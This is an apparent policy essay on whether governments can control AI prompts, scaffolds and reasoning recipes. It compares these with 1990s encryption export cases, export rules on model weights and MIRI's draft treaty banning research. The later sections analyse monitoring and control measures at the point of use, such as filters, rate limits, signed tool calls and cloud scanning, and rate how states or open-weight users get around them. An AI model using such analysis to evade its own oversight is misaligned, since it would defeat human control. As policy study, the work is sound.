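Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. It used a one-way hash function, which turns any input into a short output that nobody can feasibly reverse. Such functions were widely available, and the State Department did not control their export. Bernstein thought it made no sense to leave them uncontrolled, because it is easy to turn one into an encryption system. Snuffle showed how easy it was in fewer than four printed pages. The code left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until a user added one.

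Like a scaffold, Snuffle is a short program that gives a new capability to a component people already have. Regulators have to decide whether to control the component, the program or neither.

The State Department at first told Bernstein that he needed a licence for the code, an academic paper about it and instructions in plain English. After he sued, the department said that the paper did not need one. In May 1999, two of the three appeals judges ruled in his favour. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs, so the First Amendment's protection of speech applies to it. Requiring a licence before publication is a prior restraint, meaning that the government blocks speech in advance rather than punishing it afterwards, and US courts rarely accept such restraints.

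The judges found the encryption licensing system especially bad. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, and they had no more specific criteria to follow. They had 90 days to decide or pass the application to the President, who had no deadline. Applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

The government had argued that code differs from a recipe or a manual because it can control a machine directly. The judges answered that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this ability should not let officials license speech. A prompt is much like such a command, since it directs a computer in ordinary language. The judges also considered Bernstein's English instructions closer to the core of free speech than his code.

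However, the judges stressed that their ruling was narrow. They did not hold that all software is speech, took no position on object code and did not decide how strictly courts should review a better-designed rule. The government also had not claimed that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger the country, the situation in which the Supreme Court has suggested a prior restraint might be lawful.

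Judge Nelson, who dissented, thought the majority had overlooked that most people want to use encryption code to keep their messages secret, and few want to discuss it. He would have treated exporting the code as conduct rather than speech, while leaving Bernstein free to argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to him. Elicitation know-how is similar, in that most people who copy a scaffold want the higher score and will never read the code.

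The Ninth Circuit withdrew the majority's opinion after less than five months, in a one-paragraph order on 30 September 1999, so that a larger panel could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, 1999). The government changed its rules before the rehearing, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to the trial judge, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The best-known ruling that code is speech therefore binds no court, although lawyers still cite its reasoning.

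### Junger and the balance with national security

The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) is less famous but remains a precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department decided that four of his five programs needed a licence. He could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code without a licence, but an electronic copy would need one if it included controlled software.

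The judges unanimously held that the First Amendment protects source code. They compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. But they did not strike down the export rules. They said that courts should consider what code can do when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it, and that national security can outweigh free speech. The government has to show that the harm is real and that the restriction will reduce it "in a direct and material way". The judges sent the case back for the lower court to apply this standard to the new rules.

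A third case, *Karn v. US Department of State*, also went back to a lower court, according to a discussion published by the Belfer Center. None of the three appeals ended in a final decision on whether the encryption controls were constitutional.

### What the controls delayed

In January 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) removed most of what Bernstein and Junger had objected to. Anyone could now post open-source encryption code on the internet without a review, as long as they emailed the bureau the code or its web address by the time they posted it. They could also help foreigners work with the code. Restrictions on seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, stayed in place.

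Companies with closed products still had to submit them for a technical review, but in most cases they could ship to non-government customers 30 days after filing a complete application. Later that year the Bureau of Export Administration dropped the waiting period for the European Union and eight other countries. Mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits had to wait until June 2002 before companies could send them to most destinations without a licence, again after a 30-day review, as BIS (2002) announced. (BIS, the Bureau of Industry and Security, is the same agency under a new name.)

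Key length matters because each additional bit doubles the number of keys that an eavesdropper has to try. A computer that tests a billion keys a second needs at most this long:

| Key length | Time to try every key |
|---|---|
| 40 bits | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 2.3 years |
| 64 bits | 585 years |
| 128 bits | about 10²² years |

A thousand such computers could try every 64-bit key in seven months, so a well-funded intelligence agency could break encryption at that limit. No feasible number of computers could try every 128-bit key.

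The policy failed to keep strong encryption from people who badly wanted it. PGP had spread abroad long before the investigation of Zimmermann ended, its source code was on sale in bookshops, and foreign programmers could write their own encryption software. A criminal group or a hostile government needed only one person who could install the software.

Most people, however, never install an encryption program and use whatever comes with their browser or phone. In the 1990s, Netscape offered Americans a browser with 128-bit keys and gave most foreign users a version with 40-bit keys. A company that wanted to sell a single version worldwide had to build the weak one, so its American customers got weak encryption too. In 2015, many years after the export rules ended, researchers found that attackers could make many websites use the short keys those rules had required, because servers still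 accepted them.

I think the controls caused a good part of the delay, because companies were pressing for permission to ship stronger products, but it is hard to say how many years they added. Mass-market products might have been slow to adopt encryption even without the controls, since PGP was difficult to use, few customers asked for encryption, and a patent covered one of the main encryption methods in the United States until September 2000.

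Both effects could recur with elicitation know-how. Requiring export licences for products with powerful scaffolds might keep some features out of the versions that companies sell abroad, and so delay routine use of those features by millions of people. That delay would matter if the danger came from mass use, but it would do little against small teams of attackers who can download a scaffold and adapt it, the people safety regulators usually worry about most.

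### What the rules exclude today

eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes unclassified technology or software from the EAR once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. Posting it on an open website, placing it in a public library or presenting it at a conference open to interested people is enough. The exclusion also covers an unpublished manuscript if the author sends it to a journal, an open conference or a foreign co-author intending to make it public.

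The Code of Federal Regulations' *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2023) adds an exclusion for research results intended for publication. It covers research in science, engineering and mathematics whose results researchers normally share, but not work that they have agreed to keep secret for commercial or security reasons. A university group working on a new reasoning method would usually qualify, while a company team that plans to keep its method secret would not.

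Unlike publishing, privately explaining an unpublished scaffold to a foreign firm counts as exporting technology, even if the American engineer doing so is in California. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma explain in *Untangling AI Openness* that the "deemed export" rule treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country.

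| What somebody shares | Position under the EAR |
|---|---|
| A prompt or recipe in a paper on an open website | Outside the rules |
| A manuscript sent to a foreign journal for publication | Outside the rules |
| Scaffold code in a public repository | Outside the rules |
| Advice to a foreign firm that only repeats published work | Outside the rules |
| An unpublished scaffold, or private advice on how to build one | Subject to the rules, though often without a licence |

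The rules can apply to an export, such as the one in the last row, without requiring a licence for it. Most ordinary software is not on the Commerce Department's control list, so the engineer would usually need a licence only if the country is under embargo, the firm is on a government blacklist or the work serves a forbidden purpose such as weapons of mass destruction.

Still, the distinction between published text and private help is useful to a regulator. An experienced engineer who spends three months with a foreign team also passes on tacit knowledge that published text leaves out. This transfer is slow and leaves invoices and travel records, and the recipient cannot copy the engineer. The government recognised the difference in 2000, when it had to lift controls on technical assistance with open-source encryption code as well as on the code itself.

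A leak like Claude Code's is harder to classify because Anthropic had not agreed to the distribution. A lawyer could argue that the code therefore never became available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The published analyses of its memory design were clearly available without such restrictions.

The exclusion has two exceptions. Some published encryption software remains subject to the EAR, and so do files that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a firearm or its frame. The Commerce Department can therefore keep control of something that is already on the internet by writing a special rule, though the rule may not stop anyone from downloading it. As of 13 August 2026, the exclusion had no exception for AI.

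### The January 2025 rule on model weights

The Commerce Department came closest to controlling AI models themselves in the last days of the Biden administration. Its rule of 13 January 2025 covered the weights of "the most advanced closed-weight" models, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025). A new control-list entry, 4E091, applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and more than Epoch AI's speculative estimate of GPT-5's training compute.

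The entry excluded published weights. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, it also excluded any closed model trained with less computation than the most advanced published model. Suppose a company released the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. A competitor's closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would then be excluded too, since foreigners could already download a model that took more computation to train. A single developer in any country could therefore have raised the threshold for control, and freed the closed models below it, by publishing one model's weights.

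In its *AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS also warned cloud providers that they might be aiding a violation if they helped a customer based outside a list of approved countries train a model covered by the new entry for weights. That entry did not cover prompts, scaffolds or the text of a reasoning recipe. Foreign users could still have obtained these as before and used them with any model they could get.

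Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, so the control on weights never had a period of normal enforcement by which to judge it.

Nobel and colleagues give several reasons why the government spared open weights. Open development happens on websites that anyone in the world can read, so a ban on sharing with foreigners would in practice also ban publishing at home. Officials had also seen little evidence that the open models of the time helped adversaries much. And smaller countries that lost access to American open models might turn to Chinese ones. Nobel and colleagues think recent models from DeepSeek and Alibaba weaken the second reason, because the difference between open and closed models may be shrinking.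 These models also make a US ban less useful, since it would not apply to weights that a Chinese company publishes.

### Attempts to go further

On 29 January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, introduced a bill to separate American AI from China's. It would have banned exporting AI technology and intellectual property to China, importing them from there, and conducting joint research with many Chinese institutions. Its terms were so broad that critics thought an American could go to prison for downloading DeepSeek's model. The bill went to committee and had not come to a vote by the end of 2025.

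Covering imports as well would have addressed a weakness of ordinary export controls. GRPO, the algorithm behind R1, came from a Chinese laboratory, so no American export rule could have kept it from Americans or anyone else. But banning imports of published ideas would have required the government to stop American researchers from reading foreign papers, which is much harder to defend in court than limiting what a company sells abroad.

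Other governments have also mostly left published research alone. The EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use exports exempts technology in the public domain and basic scientific research. China has required licences since 2020 to export some AI techniques, including those behind personalised recommendations, yet DeepSeek published its training methods and model weights.

### What a legislature could change

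The exclusions for published technology and fundamental research are regulations, not constitutional rights. The Commerce Department could narrow them within its statutory limits, and Congress could order it to or change the statutes. A legislature could also control closed weights, restrict cloud services or require a licence for paid technical help to particular foreign firms. That licence requirement would still face a free-speech challenge, because advice is speech. But the government can sometimes win such a case. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to designated terrorist groups, even for peaceful purposes.

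Requiring a licence to publish papers or source code would raise a First Amendment problem. Congress could easily fix the procedural faults that the Ninth Circuit found in the encryption rules in *Bernstein* by writing specific criteria, setting short deadlines, giving applicants a quick hearing in court and making the government prove its case. But the government would still have to justify suppressing a particular text, and Congress cannot remove that obligation with an ordinary law.

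First Amendment protection is probably strongest for the know-how that is easiest to copy. A prompt is plain language, a paper is a traditional form of scientific speech, and a scaffold's source code is much like Snuffle. Protection for weights is less certain because they are billions of numbers that no human reads. Nobel and colleagues cite legal scholars on both sides, including their co-author Rozenshtein, who has argued elsewhere that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights.

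The Sixth Circuit's test would also make it hard to defend controls on a technique that is already public, because the government would have to show that the restriction directly reduces the harm. It could hardly show this for the prompt "Let's think step by step" or for a recipe that thousands of people have saved. It would have a better case for restricting an unpublished technique with a specific dangerous use, if officials learned of the technique before anyone published it.

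## A draft treaty that would ban AI research and its publication

To stop a dangerous technique before anyone publishes it, a government would have to control research itself. The most detailed plan for this comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers fear that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the full text of an agreement that would cap training runs and ban some AI research, along with publishing or teaching it. The United States and China would lead the participating countries, and the restrictions could last for decades. The drafters acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist yet.

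### Three limits on training

The agreement would set limits on the number of operations in each training run. Anyone who owns a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The table shows how long 16 unmonitored H100s, running at their full rated speed, would take to reach each limit.

| Training compute | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
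| Above 10^22 FLOP | Inspectors must approve and monitor the run, which may use only whitelisted techniques | 7 days |
| Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned, if the run continues the training of an existing model | 73 days |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | 2 years |

Real training runs are slower than this, so a secret run on so few chips would take even longer. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists the same three limits.

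The treaty would ban training runs starting at a tenth of the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk. Training DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, would have been illegal, but people could keep using it and other existing models and applying recipes that need little compute to them. The s1 recipe, for example, needed 16 H100s and about 1/400 of the compute at which monitoring begins.

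### Why the drafters would not rely on caps

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better training methods cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run just under the monitoring threshold could, after a little over four years, produce a model as capable as one that takes 10^24 FLOP today. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, reduced the compute needed 7.2-fold, equivalent to about two years of normal progress.

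One response is to keep lowering the cap. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed banning AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulating those above 10^21, with a conference at least once a year to review the limits. Unlike most compute rules, the proposal takes prompts into account. Miotti expected the limits to fall as methods improved, and gave "the discovery of new prompting techniques" as an example.

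If governments cut the lower of the two limits to a third of its value each year, it would cover a training run the size of s1's in less than three and a half years. A regulator would then have to supervise anyone who rents 16 chips for half an hour.

The conference would also have to decide how far to lower the cap for a new prompt. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from adding solved examples to a prompt at a factor of about 2 to at least 26, depending on the test. Either number could justify a new cap, and the two caps would differ by a factor of about 13.

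Miotti's ban covers possessing and using an AI system as well as developing it. Read literally, it would make a legally trained model illegal to keep once the cap fell below the compute used to train it. No government could enforce this against everyone who has downloaded open weights.

The MIRI agreement also lets officials change its thresholds, but it relies mainly on stopping the research that makes them outdated. Scher and colleagues argue that if this research continued, ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to train dangerous models. Governments would then have to monitor home computers too, which might not be possible.

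### A prompt, a scaffold and a recipe under the ban

The drafters have published two versions of the research ban. The earlier one is in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Article VIII restricts improvements to "the methods used to create frontier models" that make models more capable or make AI's "development, deployment, or use" more efficient. Article II defines these methods to exclude any that do not change a trained model's parameters, "such as prompting", although the word "use" in Article VIII seems to cover prompts and scaffolds.

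In the later paper, Scher and colleagues narrowed the ban to "methods for training general-purpose AI systems". It covers an improvement only if the improvement significantly raises capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically cuts the compute needed. Research on a particular application, such as drug discovery, stays legal if it does not advance general abilities.

Their notes on the same article are broader. There they write that the ban would need to cover all research that might increase AI's capabilities, including advances in the algorithms used for inference. They also kept the definition that excludes prompting, although the new version of the article no longer uses the phrase it defines. The two versions would probably apply to new know-how as follows:

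| New know-how | Web draft | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt that improves answers | Exempt | Outside the clause on training methods, but perhaps within the notes |
| A scaffold like Land's for the ARC puzzles | Exempt, since the weights stay the same | Outside the clause on training methods, but more likely than a prompt to fall within the notes |
| A reasoning recipe like R1's | Restricted | Restricted if the improvement is large enough |

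Whether a scaffold falls under the treaty's definition can depend on how people use it. Gai, Block and Risteski built a tree of 85 calls that changes no weights when it answers questions. They also used it to produce training material, and that use counts as "data generation", which the definition includes. Programmers who publish such a tree cannot know how readers will use it.

A technical division would sort restricted research into controlled research, which governments would monitor, and prohibited research. The ban on funding, hosting, teaching and publishing would cover only prohibited research. It would apply to governments, which would then have to pass laws to bind their own citizens.

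The head of the coalition's technical body could move the boundary immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. In the web draft, the council has 15 members and can approve the change by majority. In the paper, it starts with only the United States and China, and either can veto. A scaffold that was legal to publish could therefore be prohibited a day later, after thousands of people had copied it.

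### How much computing a new idea takes

Limiting chips would be a less intrusive way to slow research than banning it, if research needed many chips. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tested whether it does by examining 36 innovations in the initial training of language models, all used in the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett, who also helped draft the MIRI agreement, went through the papers that introduced these innovations, added up the computation in the reported experiments and estimated the speed of the hardware.

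About half of the innovations would have been possible under a limit of eight H100s, and about half under a limit on total operations equal to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model. The original transformer experiments took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a machine less than a tenth as fast as a single H100. Some ideas needed more hardware but almost no training. ZeRO, which divides the memory load of training among many chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s to test.

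These figures show what researchers used, which is not quite what they needed. Papers tend to leave out failed experiments, so the real totals were higher. But researchers with fewer chips could have run smaller experiments or waited longer for results. The total operations required are also growing by about 2.5 times a year. If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will use hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, and caps might then slow research more than they would have in the past.

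Having an idea also takes less compute than finding out that it matters. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, which saves memory. Researchers tested it mainly on small models in 2019, and its benefits became clear only as models grew. According to *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, two innovations whose benefits grow with scale account for 91% of the efficiency gains in one set of experiments, once the researchers extrapolated to a larger model. One was the transformer. Under a cap on large runs, researchers could still have invented it on eight old chips, but they might not have learned how valuable it was.

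Barnett's sample includes no scaffolds, which probably take even less computing to develop because they require no training. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it writes. If each of the 85 calls in Gai, Block and Risteski's tree produces 10,000 tokens, its 1.7-billion-parameter model needs about 3 × 10^18 operations to attempt 1,000 problems, less than a tenth of the computing used for the transformer paper.

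Longer tasks cost more. A single ARC-AGI-3 run of GPT-6 Astra cost tens of thousands of dollars, so a team comparing ten scaffolds on such games would need a large budget. But a cap on training would not restrict this work, since all of the computation is inference.

Scher and colleagues leave inference mostly alone because they want people to keep the benefits of existing models. They recognise that this works only if the world stops AI development before someone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe through use alone. After that, they write, governments would also have to control the model's use, by more invasive means. They thought the models of August 2025 did not obviously pose this problem. Models have become much stronger since then, and a better scaffold could bring one closer to that level of danger without any research covered by the ban's main clause.

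### Checking that nobody does the research

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments that distrust each other could check that a research ban is working. It lists 28 candidate mechanisms: eight for finding secret projects, twelve for watching declared laboratories, five for monitoring chips, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. They include rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, sting operations and polygraphs, though Scher notes that polygraphs have a poor scientific record. Some of the mechanisms are not ready to use.

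One mechanism well suited to reasoning recipes is to have inspectors, or their software, check the code of every training run on a monitored cluster for methods that nobody had published before the ban. A secret team could still invent a recipe on a few hidden chips, but it would risk discovery if it tried to use the recipe on a large monitored cluster.

A scaffold would never appear in such a review, because it involves no training run. To find one, inspectors would have to monitor the content of inference, including users' prompts and the models' answers. Scher notes that such monitoring gives high confidence only if it covers virtually all the relevant chips, and that no known method could reliably find every cluster of around eight H100s worldwide.

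The number of people to watch is small, at least for frontier training. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors in the published credits of six major models. After allowing for companies that publish no such lists, they estimated that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They think a few hundred of these people are critical. Scher estimates that there are tens of thousands of relevant researchers overall.

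Far more people can write a scaffold, as Land did alone. Their number is closer to the world's estimated 47 million professional software developers, a figure also given in the draft's notes.

Scher expects most researchers and investors to obey a criminal ban, and guesses that effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Scher calls this estimate speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, it would take about 42 years, rather than four, before a training run under the monitoring threshold could match a banned one.

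Progress might not slow in proportion, though, because the people who carried on could be unusually able and AI systems may soon do much of the research. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem because a government with capable enough models would no longer need to recruit human experts who might talk. The guess is also a poor guide to elicitation. A laboratory cannot train a frontier model without staff and investors, and the law can scare off both, but a hobbyist needs neither to try out prompts in their spare time.

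### Secret by law

Governments have restricted research before, and the drafters cite this as evidence that their plan is feasible. They don't claim that the precedents prove it would work.

The closest precedent is nuclear secrecy. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making atomic weapons is "born secret", as lawyers call it, meaning that it is secret from the moment it exists unless officials release it. A physicist who works out a bomb design at home, without ever seeing a government document, may not freely publish it.

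The best-known test of this rule came in 1979, when a magazine, *The Progressive*, planned to print an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The journalist Howard Morland had pieced it together from unclassified sources. A federal judge blocked publication. About six months later, a newspaper published a letter with similar information, and the government dropped the case. The Supreme Court never ruled on whether the rule violates the First Amendment, and Scher and colleagues describe the question as unresolved.

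The case suggests that a court might temporarily block a single article with exceptionally dangerous contents, but that the block loses its purpose once another publisher prints them. The argument for keeping an elicitation technique secret would be weaker from the start, because few techniques are dangerous in themselves. The technique would also be harder to contain, because readers of a scaffold paper may already have the model they need, while readers of *The Progressive* still needed plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments guard closely.

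The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets US agencies order a patent applicant not to publish, disclose or use the invention. According to Scher and colleagues, agencies have issued hundreds of such orders on cryptography. These orders work because inventors have to show the government their invention before getting a patent. People who write prompts and scaffolds seldom apply for patents, and many post their work online. A secrecy order might reach a company that wants to patent a training method, but it would come too late for work already posted in a public repository.

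Scher would fill this gap with a review before publication. Organisations and researchers doing controlled work would submit their results to inspectors, who might use software to decide faster. Review could hold back a recipe from a known laboratory for as long as the law required, but it would miss anyone the authorities had not identified as high-risk, probably including Land in 2025.

The drafters also cite export controls on encryption, although those failed to keep published code from anyone who badly wanted it. A more promising precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work. It tried to keep the scientists' skills from spreading, which is a more realistic aim than removing every copy of their writings.

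### Whether AI skills could be lost

The best argument that control can work even after publication comes from a 1995 article by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They argued that documents contain only part of what a bomb designer knows. Computer simulations of a nuclear explosion were approximate, and designers had learned from earlier tests when to trust them. If design work stopped and the last designers retired without training successors, this judgement would disappear. A later government could still build a bomb, but it would have to reinvent part of the craft.

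Nuclear weapons also provide evidence on the other side. In the 1960s, the Livermore weapons laboratory had a few young physicists with no weapons experience try to design a bomb from public information. They produced a credible design in about three years, though they never had to build it.

The argument applies fairly well to training frontier models. Rethink Priorities found that a shortage of people with the right skills helped delay replications of GPT-3. A 20-year ban would break up the teams and leave nobody with recent practice. Their successors would have the old papers, but would have to relearn why a training run on thousands of chips becomes unstable and which small experiments to trust.

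The comparison with nuclear weapons applies poorly to runnable code. A user can download Land's program, pay for access to the models and benefit without understanding why the program works. Someone who wants to improve it can try a change and see the result the same day, whereas weapons designers had to wait for a nuclear test.

Code does go out of date, because a scaffold written for a company's model stops working when the company withdraws that model. Adapting it to another model takes some skill, but current models can do much of the work. GPT-6 Astra wrote its own programs for unfamiliar games, so part of the skill is now in the weights, which do not stop working with age.

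Once know-how is published, the most a government can realistically do is restrict some of its uses. The MIRI agreement would do this with a whitelist. If officials left a published recipe off the list, nobody could legally use it in a training run above 10^22 FLOP, but everyone could still read it and apply it in smaller runs.

A ban is more likely to work on know-how that does not exist yet. If governments had stopped reasoning research in August 2024, before OpenAI announced o1, they might have delayed the method for years, because developing it took a strong base model, many chips and a skilled team. They could not have delayed chain-of-thought prompting in the same way, since amateurs found it within weeks of getting access to GPT-3. Scher thinks securing laboratories' unpublished methods would also set back a secret project at first, but warns that such methods are often small pieces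 of knowledge and hard to protect.

### Free inquiry and surveillance

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". They largely accept the objections that science depends on open publication and that nobody can know in advance which results will be dangerous or useful. But they argue that AI advances through both compute and algorithms, so a halt that limits only one of them would fail. They also hope to keep the ban narrow enough to spare nearly all research outside AI.

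For training methods, the drafters can also argue that the ban prevents more intrusive controls. If methods stop improving, governments can monitor a few thousand large clusters and leave home computers alone. This defence fails for prompts and scaffolds, because officials enforcing a ban on those would have to read what people type into AI models, which is the kind of intrusion the drafters want to avoid. The web draft's exemption for prompting is therefore more consistent with their aims than the paper's note about inference.

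The ban would still require close surveillance of some researchers. The web version of *Article IX* provides for monitoring the employment and "whereabouts" of people who have worked on restricted topics or now work in neighbouring fields. The paper version drops the monitoring of whereabouts but keeps the employment checks, interviews and auditors stationed inside organisations. Both versions require penalties strong enough to deter violations. The drafters suggest in a footnote that governments might extend the definition of crimes against humanity to cover deliberate attempts by researchers to build superintelligence.

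Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues argue that the present course is more dangerous because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligent system, with little public oversight. They add that the US government already inspects nuclear sites and restricts nuclear publications, and that narrow powers, transparency and shared international control would reduce the risk of abuse.

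How convincing this is depends mostly on how likely and how near the reader thinks superintelligence is. Someone who expects it within a few years may accept the monitoring of several thousand specialists, while someone who doubts it is coming would see permanent scientific censorship with no matching benefit. Even people who share the drafters' fears cannot yet judge how much the ban would restrict free inquiry, because the draft leaves its precise boundary to future officials. Scher's study of verification deliberately takes no position on where that boundary should be.

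## Proposals to regulate systems, clouds and agents instead of know-how

A government can restrict the capable models and chips people need to run a scaffold while still letting everyone read about scaffolds. Two papers examine this approach. Goemans and colleagues (2026) consider who besides a model's developer could take on some of the responsibility. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty controls that could apply each time somebody uses a model. Most depend on a company that serves the model and sees the requests, so they do little about people who run open weights themselves.

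### What each kind of gain depends on

Goemans and colleagues distinguish three ways to get better results without a better base model. Asset gain comes from things like classified data. Inference gain comes from using more computation on an answer, which requires chips. Systems gain comes from scaffolds, tools, better prompts or fine-tuning for a narrow task, and depends mainly on know-how that spreads freely.

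A copied scaffold has no effect until somebody runs it. Goemans and colleagues point out that many advances combine several kinds of gain. Their example is a hacking agent that needs a scaffold to recognise security flaws and a lot of inference compute to test many possible attacks. Whoever controls the model or the chips therefore has some control over the scaffold, unless the user can get a model or chips elsewhere.

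A user denied access to a stronger model can often make up part of the difference by paying for more computation on a weaker one. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

### Duties for firms, agents and clouds

System governance, the first option Goemans and colleagues discuss, would place duties on firms whose products are much more capable than the models inside them. Poetiq might qualify because of its scaffold for the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Such a firm would test its product and reduce the risks, as model developers do now. Goemans and colleagues expect regulators to have trouble finding the few relevant firms among the many that build on AI models. The option also requires a firm to regulate, but Land published a scaffold as code and sold no service, so anyone who downloads it becomes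 the operator.

Entity governance applies to whole organisations. A company might have to review a new scaffold for misuse before releasing it, and stricter versions would require the company to register or obtain authorisation. Goemans and colleagues concede that this approach hardly reaches open-weight models or scattered developers, that licences may protect established companies from competitors, and that compliance can become box-ticking.

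Agent governance would limit what AI agents may access and give each one an identifier, so that others can trace what it did. A bank could then turn away agents without an identifier. These measures would help more against careless operators than against attackers, who could leave out the identifier and pose as human customers.

Cloud governance comes closest to controlling the use of a technique. A cloud company could verify its customers' identities, scan some of their activity for dangerous content, or look for unusual amounts of computation. Goemans and colleagues have doubts about all three. Critics consider identity checks incompatible with privacy rules, scanning at the necessary scale may be neither legal nor commercially viable, and a harmful project may not use enough computation to stand out. Goemans and colleagues think the signals work better in combination. For example, a content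 warning together with a jump in computation could justify opening specific logs, unless a verified customer has a legitimate reason for the work. Nobody has yet studied in depth whether this is feasible.

They argue that governments should prepare these options now, because waiting until rules for models have clearly failed would leave governments without an alternative. They don't claim that any of the options is ready.

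### Twenty controls at the point of use

Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, went further into the practical details and sorted possible controls by purpose:

| Purpose | Commercial basis today | Not yet available |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring: recording how people use a model | Counting tokens; counting reasoning and cached tokens separately; recording the region that handles a request; identifying customers and tracing their requests | Logging which parts of a model are active; measuring energy per request |
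| Verification: checking that the records are true | Signing tool calls; reporting test results; logging the sources a model retrieves; showing its reasoning | Proof from sealed hardware of which model ran; mathematical proof of how an answer arose; a certificate for each answer |
| Enforcement: limiting use | Account-based access; output filters; regional limits; rate limits; permissions for agents' actions; sandboxes for tools; suspending accounts or models | None |

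Ansari rated each control as one of the following: deployable now, near-term (two to three years), in need of research (five to ten years) or speculative. In doubtful cases, Ansari chose the less optimistic rating. The evidence came from product documentation that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon had online in May 2026, which Ansari searched for keywords but did not read in full.

Fifteen controls count as deployable because at least one major provider already runs the underlying technology. Companies built most of it for their own purposes, such as counting tokens to bill customers and limiting request rates to share out capacity. A deployable rating doesn't mean that a regulator could rely on the result. For instance, providers publish test results for their models, but outsiders have no technical way to confirm that the tests ran as described.

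The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater, an engineer who had not seen Ansari's ratings, assessed seven of the twenty controls and agreed on five. The engineer rated signing tool calls and showing a model's reasoning "near-term", where Ansari had rated both "deployable". Ansari kept the original ratings. Using the engineer's would have reduced the number of deployable controls from fifteen to thirteen.

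Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when raters agree on everything, was 0.74 when small disagreements counted less than large ones and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. The sample had only seven controls, so changing one rating would move the 0.74 by about 0.13. This check covered only the ratings of whether the technology is ready. Nobody repeated the ratings of whom the controls would stop.

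### Why a state can get around them

For those ratings, Ansari combined each of three resource levels with each of four roles. The table shows how many of the twenty controls were rated adequate. It omits the model's original developer, to whom most of the controls don't apply.

| Adversary | Low resources | Medium resources | High resources, such as a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, who sends requests | 13 | 6 | 3 |
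| Deployer, who runs the model | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Fine-tuner, who retrains the model | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The state-level deployer scores zero because it can run a model in its own data centre, bypassing the platform's meters, filters and account checks. Ansari rates seventeen controls inadequate in this case and three partial: proof from sealed hardware, signed tool calls and rate limits.

Even "partial" seems generous if the goal is to slow a known technique. A signature can show that a record came from a provider and wasn't altered, but a state using its own copy of a model doesn't need the signature. Ansari sees value in rate limits because a deployer must still go through a commercial platform to reach commercial scale, but a spy agency may not want that scale.

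Running a model independently doesn't require a state's resources, either. The ratings cover use through commercial providers, and Ansari treats open weights on private machines as a gap in that coverage. The nine adequate ratings for controls against a deployer with few resources are therefore little evidence that those controls would work against a hobbyist with a downloaded model.

### The same scaffold on a hosted model

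The tree of 85 calls that Gai, Block and Risteski tested on mathematics problems works with almost any model, so comparing its use in several places is a good way to see the difference.

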